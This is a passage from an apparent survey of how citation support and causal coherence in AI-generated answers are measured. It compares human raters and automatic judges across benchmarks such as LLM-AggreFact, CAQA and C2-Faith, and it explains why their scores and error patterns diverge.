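**Deep-research agents.** These systems search at length and write long reports, which are slow for people to check. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that Gemini's deep-research agent supplied an average of 111 effective citations per report. If each citation took 73 seconds to check, the average time the AIS annotators eventually needed for a conversational item, one person would need more than two hours per report. The benchmark recruited three experts for each of 50 tasks to validate its score for report quality, not its separate citation score.

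Programs, rather than people, have done much of the citation checking. *DeepTRACE* (2025) used automatic metrics and reported citation accuracy of 79.1% for GPT-5's deep-research mode and 72.3% for YouChat's. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had three language models judge 11,943 pairs, each matching a claim with a YouTube video, and used people only to validate the models as judges.

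### Figures that cannot be compared

The headline figures from these audits look alike, but they count different things.

| Audit and figure | Share of what | What the audit counted |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 51.5% | Statements about the outside world | Full support from the statement's own citations |
| Liu and colleagues, 74.5% | Citations | Full support, or a necessary part of it |
| EBU, 31% | Whole answers | A significant sourcing issue, including no link |
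| *Does the Citation Matter?*, 67% | Statements | Support from the cited pages |
| *Promise or Precaution*, 88% | Whole outputs | Complete or almost complete accuracy |
| *DeepTRACE*, 72.3% for YouChat | Citations | Accuracy according to automatic metrics |

The rise in YouChat's citation figure from 63.6% in 2023 to 72.3% in 2025 does not show that its citations improved, because the product mode, the questions and the judge all changed. Subtracting EBU's 31% from 100% does not give a figure comparable to Liu and colleagues' 51.5%, because EBU's figure is a share of answers and theirs is a share of statements.

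The same ratings can yield very different rates, depending on whether minor issues count. By the EBU's counts, 67% of answers had no significant sourcing issue, but only 42% had none at all. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* audit, in which fact checkers annotated chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, gives no comparable support rate. It assesses sourcing under "transparency", together with whether a chatbot admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.

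Citation scores also differ between benchmarks for deep-research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% and another where the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. The paper notes that the first benchmark assumes the cited links work. Evaluators can count dead links as failures or exclude them, as they can with undecided claims.

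### Why raters disagree

**Background knowledge and inference.** Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. The source supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes only if the reader adds the numbers, knows that these films make up the trilogy, and assumes that the claim is about the theatrical versions. One rater may treat these steps as part of ordinary reading, while another may treat them as information missing from the source. The same problem arises when a claim draws on several passages that the reader has to connect.

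Names cause a simpler version of the problem. In one case, the answer was about Ann Veneman, but the passage identified its subject only as "she" and "veneman". Three of five annotators rejected the answer because they couldn't be sure it was the same person. In similar cases, the experts rejected answers that the annotators had accepted. Rashkin and colleagues concluded that guidelines must say when a surname is enough. Such a rule makes raters agree more often, but the score then depends partly on the rule.

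**Partial support.** Under a yes-or-no rule, a claim with one unsupported detail fails, and raters have to decide whether a difference in wording counts as an unsupported detail. The five-point scale let them record partial support. Raters who used it found the task easiest, but they took longer on claims they considered "somewhat" or "mostly not" attributable. The researcher still has to choose the rating at which a claim counts as attributable.

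Raters can disagree about whether a claim is too vague to check. One summary in the AIS study included the claim that a Dr Russell "says that anyone can improve their tasting skills in four hours". The annotators found this clear enough to check, but the experts did not. Raters who interpret a sentence differently may also disagree about whether the source supports it, even if they read the source in the same way.

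Raters in every version of the AIS task said reading the source was the slowest part. A rater can accept a copied sentence as soon as they find it in the article, but has to read the whole article to be sure that a fact is missing. By the end of the study, annotators took about 264 seconds to rate each summary, compared with 73 for each conversational answer, and they agreed least about the attribution of summaries. A tired rater can miss the supporting sentence or assume it is there.

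Experts can disagree even when they use the same guidelines and transcripts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which warnings from an AI auditor were meaningful. They reached only slight to fair agreement, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct. The paper recommends having several clinicians rate the same cases before faulting a judge for disagreeing with them. It also treats some disagreements, such as those over whether a note is complete enough, as information to keep.

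### What split labels do to a validation score

Researchers often keep only the majority label for each claim and discard the individual votes. Suppose five people each rate 100 claims. All five agree that 50 are supported and 10 are not. They split three to two on the other 40, with the majority accepting 25 and rejecting 15. The attributable rate is 75% by majority vote, 50% if all five raters must accept a claim, and 90% if one is enough. Readers who have only the majority labels can calculate only the 75% figure.

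Suppose an automatic judge matches the majority label on 90 of the 100 claims. A rater picked at random for each claim would match the majority on all 60 unanimous claims and, on average, on three-fifths of the 40 split claims, or 84 in total, so the judge appears to be better than a person. But the 90% score doesn't show which claims the judge got wrong. Its ten errors could all be on split claims, where two of the five raters agreed with it each time, or all on unanimous claims, where none of the raters made the same mistake.

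*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in real data. The study used MNLI, a dataset in which five people had labelled whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. This is close to the question a judge of attribution has to answer. On one set of about 10,000 items, alpha was 0.70 between the people and 0.72 between their majority label and the majority verdict of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, so the model seemed to do as well as the people.

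The result changed when Elangovan and colleagues separated the items by how much people agreed. On the 16% of items with the most disagreement, alpha was 0.04 between people and 0.37 between the model and the majority. On the 58% where all five people agreed, alpha was 1 between people and 0.83 between the model and the majority. They conclude that noisy labels can make a model judge falsely appear to approximate the human majority.

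Part of that contrast comes from the method. The researchers selected the unanimous items for perfect human agreement, and a majority vote is steadier than the individual ratings that enter the human alpha. The model's error rate on the unanimous items is easier to interpret. It disagreed with all five people on 11% of those items in MNLI and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but an overall agreement score would still combine these errors with those on items that divided people. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's results separately for each level of human agreement.

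### Support without use of the source

Human ratings measure whether a careful reader thinks the source supports an answer, not whether the model used the source. In the AIS study, Rashkin and colleagues included two versions of T5 that saw the question and the conversation but never the document. Raters still judged 25.2% of the smaller version's interpretable answers, and 21.8% of the larger version's, to be attributable to that document.

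## Automatic judges compared with human labels

Researchers test an automatic judge on claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. LLM-AggreFact, the main public collection of such claims, combines eleven datasets, including news summaries, meeting summaries and long answers to questions. The judge receives one claim and one document at a time and decides whether the document fully supports the claim. If it gives a probability instead of a verdict, 0.5 or more normally counts as support.

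The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard ranks judges by their average balanced accuracy across eleven datasets. Each dataset counts equally, although their sizes differ greatly. RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries that language models wrote from given texts, supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims. WiCE, which contains Wikipedia claims to be checked against web pages, supplies 358. On average, an error on a WiCE claim therefore affects the final score about 46 times as much as an error on a RAGTruth claim.

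The best judges are nearly tied. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the six highest averages on the leaderboard of 15 November 2026 ranged from 77.8% to 79.5%. The top systems were decision models, a type released in 2026 that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines three models, scored 79.51%, with a 95% interval from 78.47% to 80.53%. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the combination scored 80.0%, while one of the three, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6% alone. The system is a product of Hobbs and Hinson's company, but they froze it before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

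Scores vary widely between the datasets behind these averages. The six leading judges all score about 90% on REVEAL, which tests steps of model-written reasoning against Wikipedia, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, where guessing gives 50%.

### Equal scores, different errors

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can reject quite different claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five judges on the validation set of LLM-AggreFact, splitting RAGTruth into its four original subsets to give 14 datasets in total. Two judges were prompted language models, gpt-4-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo. The other three were MiniCheck models, which are smaller and trained specifically to check claims against documents. The largest, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and gpt-4-turbo had 76.2%.

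Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between the claims that each judge flagged as unsupported:

overlap = number of claims both judges flag / number of claims at least one judge flags

If two judges each flag 20 claims and 12 of them are the same, they flag 28 different claims in total, so their overlap is 12/28, or 43%. The overlap between the two leading judges was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. It was lower where unsupported claims were rare. Developers who read different judges' flags to find out what a system gets wrong may therefore get different lists of problems.

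The judges also made opposite kinds of error. On ExpertQA, gpt-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy. Newer judges also differ in this way. In the November 2026 test, the two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson used accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones, while their frontier model was stricter. Compared with the frontier model alone, the combined models accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but rejected 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. The stricter judge is the better choice for a team that wants to catch every bad citation, even though the average scores are practically the same.

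**Error rates of whole systems.** A judge that is fairly accurate on single claims can still distort a system's overall score. On one dataset of interview summaries, all five judges in the study by Godbole and Jia had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. Yet gpt-4-turbo underestimated the error rate by 12.3 points, and the smallest MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2 points. These gaps grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points when a summary counted as supported only if every claim in it was. On RAGTruth, by contrast, the judges consistently overestimated error rates, so the direction of a judge's bias on one dataset doesn't predict its direction on another.

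Rankings were less affected. On the eight datasets with at least six systems, gpt-4-turbo misjudged an average of 26% of system pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%, either finding a significant difference where human labels showed none or missing one that human labels showed. No judge reversed a significant difference, but there were few to reverse, because most of the systems were too similar, and the samples too small, for human labels to separate them.

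Conversely, a judge can match the average human rating but disagree with human raters on individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. Human raters gave its answers an average of 1.632 out of 2 for being grounded in the retrieved text, and GPT-5.4 gave them 1.667. But Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, was only 0.40. The averages were close because the judge's ratings above and below the human ones largely cancelled out.

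### Copied wording and long documents

Judges respond partly to shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured shared wording with ROUGE-2 precision, the fraction of a claim's pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the document. For example, if the document reads "The museum opened in 1987", it contains three of the four pairs in the false claim "The museum opened in 1978". It contains none of the six pairs in the true claim "Its doors have been open since 1987".

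All five judges tended to make the errors this example suggests. Among summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the document. They also rejected supported claims more often when those claims shared little wording with it. The study compared different claims, not rewordings of the same claim, so paraphrased claims may also have been harder to judge for other reasons. Still, these judges are likely to score a system that copies its sources higher than one that explains them equally accurately in its own words, which creates an incentive to copy.

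**Splitting the document.** Some judges can read only a few hundred words at a time. The usual solution is to split the document into chunks, check the claim against each one and keep the highest result:

verdict on the document = highest verdict on any single chunk

This works if one chunk contains all the support. If the necessary facts are on different pages, every chunk gets a "no", and so does the claim. The *RARR* formula has the same problem with separate snippets.

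To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B once on whole documents and once on chunks of 500 tokens. It accepted 6% fewer claims on average with chunks. They picked out the claims whose matching word pairs did not all occur in one chunk. On eight of eleven datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. Fewer than 5% changed the other way. When all the matching word pairs were in one chunk, fewer than 10% of the verdicts changed on nine of the eleven datasets. Chunking also made the judge reject more of the claims that really were unsupported, but only because it rejected more claims of every kind.

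Overlapping chunks help when a supporting sentence crosses a chunk boundary, but not when two necessary facts are pages apart. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used overlapping windows of 600 characters. They warn against showing the judge only the beginning of each passage, which made the rate of unsupported citations appear several times higher.

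Selecting source sentences for each claim is more promising because the sentences can come from different parts of the document. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. Compared with using the full source, this reduced the share of human-marked errors that the judge found from 92.7% to 90.8% and increased false alarms from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

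**Long claims.** In ten of the eleven datasets each claim is a single sentence, but in AggreFact-CNN it is a whole news summary, averaging 3.2 sentences. The six leading judges score only 63.9% to 67.8% on that dataset. Hobbs and Hinson's combined system, which splits each claim into parts and checks each part with more than one model, scored 76.45%. This is its largest advantage on any dataset, and without AggreFact-CNN its lead over its own two decision models shrinks to about one point. The test did not separate the effect of splitting claims from the effect of using several models.

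### Moving a judge to a new dataset

A judge that works well on one set of answers may fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers on 1,610 human-labelled items from the four datasets in AttributionBench. Five measure similarity. The simplest of these counts shared words, and BERTScore compares the words of the claim and the evidence by their meaning in context. The other three were trained to check whether evidence supports a claim: an NLI model trained on general text, another trained on fact-checking data, and MiniCheck.

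The table gives the AUROC of the general NLI model, MiniCheck and BERTScore. The last column is for Claude Opus 4.8, a prompted language model that Ding and colleagues tested separately on a smaller sample.

| Dataset | Average evidence | General NLI model | MiniCheck | BERTScore | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, short claims | 103 words | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Stanford-GenSearch, search engine answers | 82 words | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
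| ExpertQA, answers to experts' questions | 174 words | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| LFQA, long answers | 321 words | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The general NLI model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA. BERTScore reached 0.69 on AttributedQA and 0.91 on LFQA, where counting shared words reached 0.80. BERTScore doesn't test whether one text follows from another, so its success on LFQA suggests that unsupported sentences in that dataset resemble the evidence less than supported ones do. A similarity score that does well for this reason would miss the error in a sentence copied from the evidence with one number wrong.

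Long answers alone don't explain the collapse. Ding and colleagues also tested HAGRID, a separate collection of long answers with 2,150 labelled items, and the general NLI model scored highest there, at 0.80. HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations, so long evidence could still be the cause. But raising the NLI model's input limit from 256 to 512 tokens did not improve its score on LFQA. For evidence between 89 and 180 words, the model scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA, so evidence length can't account for every difference between the datasets.

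Not all NLI models failed on LFQA. The one trained on fact-checking data scored 0.72, and MiniCheck largely avoided the problem, scoring 0.85. MiniCheck was also the safest single choice across the four datasets, averaging 0.044 below the best scorer for each dataset. Picking the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth lost 0.172. For example, this rule chose BERTScore for AttributedQA, where the NLI model would have been much better.

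Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the collapse, at about 100 times the cost. It was not always the best judge, and it returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 sampled items. Giving all of these a neutral 0.50 would lower its AUROC to between 0.71 and 0.89. The prompt also cut off the evidence after 1,500 characters. The average LFQA item contains more than that, so the judge could probably have done better on LFQA with the full text.

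Ding and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight other datasets from LLM-AggreFact, with 7,336 items. Four different scorers came first on at least one dataset, and the general NLI model ranged from 0.49 on WiCE to 0.95 on REVEAL. They recommend labelling a sample of the answers to be scored and using it to choose the scorer. They tested only how well the scorers judge single items, so the study does not show that choosing a different scorer would change which system ranks first.

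### One set of citations, five judges

When nobody has labelled the answers, different judges can report very different rates of unsupported citations. Goo and colleagues used four open models to write cited answers to questions about scientific papers, with and without two published research pipelines. Five judges then checked the same citations. The most lenient judge found as few as about 3% unsupported, and the strictest found roughly 14% to 18%.

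Goo and colleagues had first tested the judges on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages from SciFact, which people had labelled.

| Judge | Type | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | Small model trained to judge attribution | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own check | Part of a research pipeline | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 46% | 92% |
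| RAGAS | Splits the answer into claims | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | NLI model | 25% | 97% |

The judges differ mostly in strictness. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa give continuous scores, and their AUROCs on SciFact were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.90, with overlapping intervals. With suitable cut-offs, the three would separate supported from unsupported claims about equally well.

Strictness does not explain all of the disagreement, however. The three judges also checked the same 300 cited sentences from the pipelines. Goo and colleagues calculated their agreement on what to flag:

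agreement on flags = 2 × citations both judges flag / (citations judge A flags + citations judge B flags)

Agreement on which citations were unsupported was between 0.27 and 0.30 for every pair of judges, while agreement on which were supported was at least 0.90. The published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations as unsupported, GPT-4o flagged 20 and DeBERTa flagged 53. AttrScore and DeBERTa shared nine flags, and twice that number divided by their combined 66 flags gives an agreement of 0.27. Even if DeBERTa had flagged all 13 of AttrScore's citations, agreement would have been only 0.39, because DeBERTa flagged so many others. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations but shared only five. Because these counts are small, the 95% interval for that pair's agreement is wide, from 0.08 to 0.50.

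Goo and colleagues attribute much of the rise from 3% to 18% to strict judges rejecting good citations. That is plausible, but the judges' error rates must have differed between these answers and SciFact. A judge that accepts only a quarter of supported claims would flag at least three-quarters of all citations, and DeBERTa flagged fewer than a fifth. The true rate is unknown because nobody labelled the citations, and it can't be calculated from the error rates on SciFact.

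### Partial support and connected facts

Most of these datasets have only two labels, which makes it hard to see what kind of unsupported claim a judge accepts. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, built a benchmark called CAQA with four labels: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. They used a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "Heath Ledger – stars in – *10 Things I Hate About You*", and took the facts needed to answer each question. Removing one fact made the evidence partially supportive, and replacing the answer with another of the same type made it contradictory. ChatGPT then turned the facts into ordinary text, producing 161,174 examples without manual labelling.

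Hu and colleagues tested 25 judges and found that they often accepted partial support as full support. In one example of partial support, the answer says that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in the film, but the citation says only that Ledger stars in it. GPT-4 was the best at recognising partial support, but its F1 for that category was only 0.46, or 0.52 when its prompt included examples. Treating partial support as full support inflates any attributable rate that requires support for the whole claim.

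Shared keywords also misled the judges. For example, a system asked for a video game's soundtrack might name one and cite a passage about the game's designer. Judges often accepted such citations even though the passage mentioned only the game and not its music. Judges also had trouble connecting evidence. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.69 when a single citation contained the answer and 0.45 when it had to follow a chain of facts through several citations.

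Splitting answers into smaller facts did not bring automatic judges into agreement with people. For 200 partially supported answers, people labeled 58% of the smaller facts as supported, while GPT-4 labeled 84% as supported. Models that Hu and colleagues had trained on CAQA labeled only 18% or 19% as supported.

That training had raised the models' overall F1 on CAQA above 0.92, but a high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. One of the models, Vicuna-13B, scored 0.38 on 215 human-labelled answers from ALCE, and 0.52 after further training on a few of those answers. The models probably learned to recognise how CAQA's examples were made. CAQA's automatic labels don't seem to be the reason, because when people relabelled 300 examples, the judges' scores under the human labels had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores under the automatic ones.

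The models in that study are now old, but newer ones make a similar mistake. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested frontier models on legal citations. When the cited authority discussed the right legal topic but made a different point, the models accepted the citation 40% to 63% of the time. Human readers are also likely to miss these errors, since the source looks right at first glance.

A system designed for one field can do better. *GANDR* (2026) compared its checker of legal claims with two law-trained annotators on 148 small claims. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, including partially supported ones, and 80.2% of its flags were justified. The annotators worked on the project but did not see the checker's verdicts.

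### What the judge sees and what it is asked

An automatic judge needs the source, but many general-purpose judges receive only the question and the answer. Kumar and colleagues gave three models 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, first without the source documents and then with them. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the least accurate model with the documents was far more accurate than the best model without them.

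In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found no error in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that contained a price per square foot.

Many evaluators have a correct answer on file and might give it to the judge along with the source, but this can make the judge less accurate. On news summaries, a judge with only the article had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a good human-written summary lowered this to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compared the two summaries and flagged whatever the human one had left out. On questions with a single correct answer, adding the answer to the source raised balanced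 accuracy by about 0.05. A reference answer is therefore risky for judging support when a good response could include facts that the reference omits.

The judge also does worse with the wrong source. Given a passage that belonged to a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Hiding the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering recall by 2 to 5 points. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint was a simple improvement that cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Unlike the results on LLM-AggreFact, these counts cover only errors in longer answers, and the judge saw each answer three times, with a complaint from any of the three counted. The absolute numbers are therefore high, but the comparisons use the same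 procedure throughout.

The wording of a judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Goo and colleagues ran AttrScore on 802 labelled claims with two prompts. With their own prompt, it accepted 94% of supported claims and rejected 48% of unsupported ones. With the standard prompt, it accepted 87% of supported claims and rejected 72% of unsupported ones.

A judge can also be prompted to check the wrong property. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human labels of factual correctness on 900 answers. Each question came with a short reference answer. Judges prompted to check whether the reference supported the answer often flagged true details that the reference did not mention. Most judges agreed more closely with the human labels when prompted to check factual correctness instead. An attributability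 score measures support rather than truth, so its judge should be prompted to check support.

**Self-preference and length.** Language models that grade the general quality of answers tend to favour their own writing and can overrate longer answers. Much less evidence exists on whether these biases affect judgements of support. Valjakka and colleagues marked the cases in which a model judged its own answers and excluded them from their main conclusions. On news summaries from RAGTruth, Godbole and Jia found that gpt-4-turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small open models but by only 0.8 points for larger systems, which were GPT models like the judge. Self-preference could produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the small models may have differed in other ways, such as paraphrasing more clumsily.

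### Cheap judges and frontier judges

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested whether an expensive judge is worth its price. They prepared a long report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes, and introduced errors into about 60% of its cited claims. For example, they changed one claim to say that the Taylor series is a finite sum, although the cited textbook says it is infinite. Eight models then judged 624 pairs of claims and web pages, deciding whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

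The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. For factual support, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.750, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.649, and the second-cheapest judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 0.724. The 95% intervals of all eight judges overlapped. For relevance, the third-cheapest judge, GPT-5-mini, had the highest F1 score, 0.908, while the much more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.700.

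The judges may still differ in quality even though their intervals overlap. The intervals are wide because only 18.4% of the claims, about 115, counted as supported. All the judges saw the same claims, so comparing their verdicts directly might have revealed differences that can't be seen from the separate intervals.

The reference labels are another weakness. A council of six language models produced them, and a human reviewer checked every decision and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. If all six models made the same mistake and the reviewer missed it, a judge that repeated the mistake was marked correct. Two of the eight judges were also on the council. GPT-5-mini ranked first on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on factual support. On the disputed factual-support decisions, GPT-5.4-mini scored highest at 0.780, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672.

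The judges erred mostly by rejecting claims that had support. They rejected between 18% and 47% of these, while correctly rejecting between 86% and nearly 100% of the edited claims, depending on the type of edit. Godbole and Jia had found the opposite on most of their datasets, where judges were better at accepting supported claims than at catching unsupported ones. Deliberately planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make by themselves, and support is easier to overlook in a long web page.

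The wording of the relevance prompt also contributed to the disagreements. Judges had to decide whether the page provided "supporting information" for the claim, which overlaps with the separate question about factual support, so they disagreed about pages that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim.

Even a cheap judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other when the task is narrow. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models supported their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, and deepseek-v4-flash judged whether the quotations supported the claims. On 70 cases, the judge's kappa was 0.86 with one human annotator and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.85 between the two annotators. It probably helped that the judge only had to check short quotations and not search a long document.

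Automatic judging may not require a language model. Kumar and colleagues used a small NLI model to link each claim to individual sentences of its source. On RAGTruth, the NLI model found about as many of the marked errors as a prompted language model (92.7% against 91.5%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase more, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, close to chance.

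Human labels are still needed even when several frontier models are used as judges. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items from AttributionBench. The two models agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83, but their kappa with the human labels was only about 0.47. They matched the human labels on 93% and 88% of AttributedQA items, but on only 58% and 63% of ExpertQA items. Some of the human labels may be wrong, particularly on ExpertQA, where every judge does badly. But the models could also be making the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require new labels for the disputed items from people who have time to read the sources closely.

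## Judges tested on causal statements and reasoning steps

Causal coherence depends on how claims connect, so researchers measure it by splitting an explanation into causal links or reasoning steps and calculating the share that a judge accepts. These scores differ in what they count and in what the judge compares each link or step with.

### Scores for links, chains and steps

A causal link is a statement that one thing leads to another, such as "coffee lowers inflammation". The simplest score covers the links that an answer states:

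link validity = number of stated causal links that the judge accepts / number of stated causal links

*The Illusion of What If* uses this formula in its scoring method, PRISM. GPT-5.4 extracts the relations that a response presents as a cause, condition, result or consequence, and judges them by the response's own wording. A response without causal links scores 0. This suits the benchmark's questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, because any useful answer has to describe consequences.

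The rule gives the wrong result for the coffee question. "Coffee drinkers had less liver disease, but coffee may not be the cause" states no causal link, so it would score 0. The unsupported answer that coffee lowers inflammation and so protects the liver would probably score 1.

Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, score chains of events in which each event is supposed to cause the next:

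chain causality = number of correct links / (number of events in the chain − 1)

In an example from Koupaee and colleagues, a chain has seven events, and the fourth is the one to explain. The judge accepts the first two links, rejects the next two and accepts the last two, so chain causality is 4/6, or 67%. But both rejected links involve the fourth event, so the chain doesn't explain it. They therefore add two scores. "Coherence" is the length of the longest unbroken run of correct links, here 2. "Informativeness" is the length of the unbroken run that includes the event to be explained, here 0.

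For each link, their judge, GPT-4, assesses only whether the first event can, in general, cause the second. This does not establish that the first event caused the second on this occasion.

Other scores start from a list of correct links. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, wrote 3,062 questions about images and videos, and experts drew a graph of causes and effects for each one. GPT-4o then checks which links of the graph appear in a model's explanation:

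link recall = number of reference links that the explanation expresses / number of reference links

On average, the eleven models tested mentioned 49% to 70% of the objects, properties and events in the graphs but only 17% to 31% of the links between them. Correct answers don't guarantee better explanations. When the researchers trained one model on answers alone, its accuracy rose from 53% to 68%, but its link recall (the share of links it mentioned) fell from 21% to 9%. The trained model may just have explained less. Link recall penalises a short explanation even if everything in it is correct, and it doesn't penalise invented links.

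Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *CDF-RAG*, apply a similar idea to retrieval-augmented generation. Their system retrieves ordinary passages together with cause-and-effect pairs from a graph, and calculates a "causal consistency score":

causal consistency = number of retrieved causal links that the answer preserves / number of retrieved causal links

If the score is too low, the system writes the answer again. An answer that needs only one of five retrieved links would score 20%, however accurate it was. The graph can also include pairs that its source texts don't support, because GPT-4 relies partly on its own knowledge when approving each pair.

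*CDF-RAG* leaves this score out of its main results, which cover accuracy, the relevance of the retrieved material, how much of that material lies on a verified causal path, and groundedness, an ordinary support score. Groundedness was between 0.65 and 0.67 on a set of medical questions. The main comparison calculates it by tracing parts of the answer to phrases in the retrieved material, but a later test of the system's components uses similarity in meaning between sentences, which is a poor way to tell "A causes B" from "B causes A". None of these figures measures how often the causal statements in the answers were right.

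Reasoning steps have a score of their own:

step validity = number of steps that follow from the earlier steps / number of steps

| Score | What the judge compares with | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Link validity, *The Illusion of What If* | The answer itself | A source that contradicts the answer |
| Chain causality, Koupaee and colleagues | General knowledge | Whether the cause operated in this case |
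| Link recall, Tang and colleagues | A graph drawn by experts | Links that the explanation invents |
| Causal consistency, Khatibi and colleagues | Causal links from the search step | Links that the answer invents |
| Step validity | The earlier steps | A false starting point or a missing step |

Because a perfectly coherent story can still contradict its source, an answer with sources needs a further score, which applies the usual test of support to each link:

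link support = number of stated causal links that the evidence supports / number of stated causal links

This score is undefined for an answer with no causal links, and leaving such answers out of the average is fairer than scoring them 0.

### Four causal errors in the coffee answer

An answer can misuse the coffee passage, which reports only a correlation, in several ways.

| Answer | Error | What the judge has to notice |
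|---|---|---|
| Coffee protects the liver. | Strength: an association becomes a cause | The study only observed people |
| People give up coffee when their livers fail, which explains the difference. | Direction: illness now affects coffee drinking | The passage doesn't establish this direction |
| The coffee drinkers exercised more, so they had less liver disease. | Missing step: how exercise affects the liver | The passage doesn't connect the two facts |
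| They drank coffee for years and then had healthier livers, so the coffee worked. | Time order taken as proof of a cause | Exercise could also explain the result |

All four answers state their causal links clearly, so a judge that saw only the answer could accept every one. A judge asked whether such links are plausible would probably accept them too, since illness does change people's habits and exercise can improve health. A judge would have to compare the answers with the passage to find that the passage supports none of them.

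Link support would be 0 in each case, so a developer couldn't use it to find out what went wrong. Separate marks for direction, strength, completeness and time order would identify the error. They would also show that "Coffee protects the liver" needs only a weaker verb, while the answer about people giving up coffee needs a different source.

### Planted errors in mathematical reasoning

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested whether language models can judge reasoning steps. They started from PRM800K, a public collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, with human labels on every step. They kept 450 solutions in which every step was correct and moved the solution forward. The median length was 13 steps.

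In each solution, a language model rewrote one step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. For example, it changed "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", and "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". The equation "4! = 24" is true, so a judge that only checks whether each step is true would accept it. The altered step came between 30% and 90% of the way through the solution, so that judges could not succeed by inspecting only the beginning or the end.

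Mittal and Arike tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini as judges. In the single-step task, each judge received the earlier steps and one more step, and had to decide whether it followed. In the whole-solution task, each judge received the whole solution and had to give the position of the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

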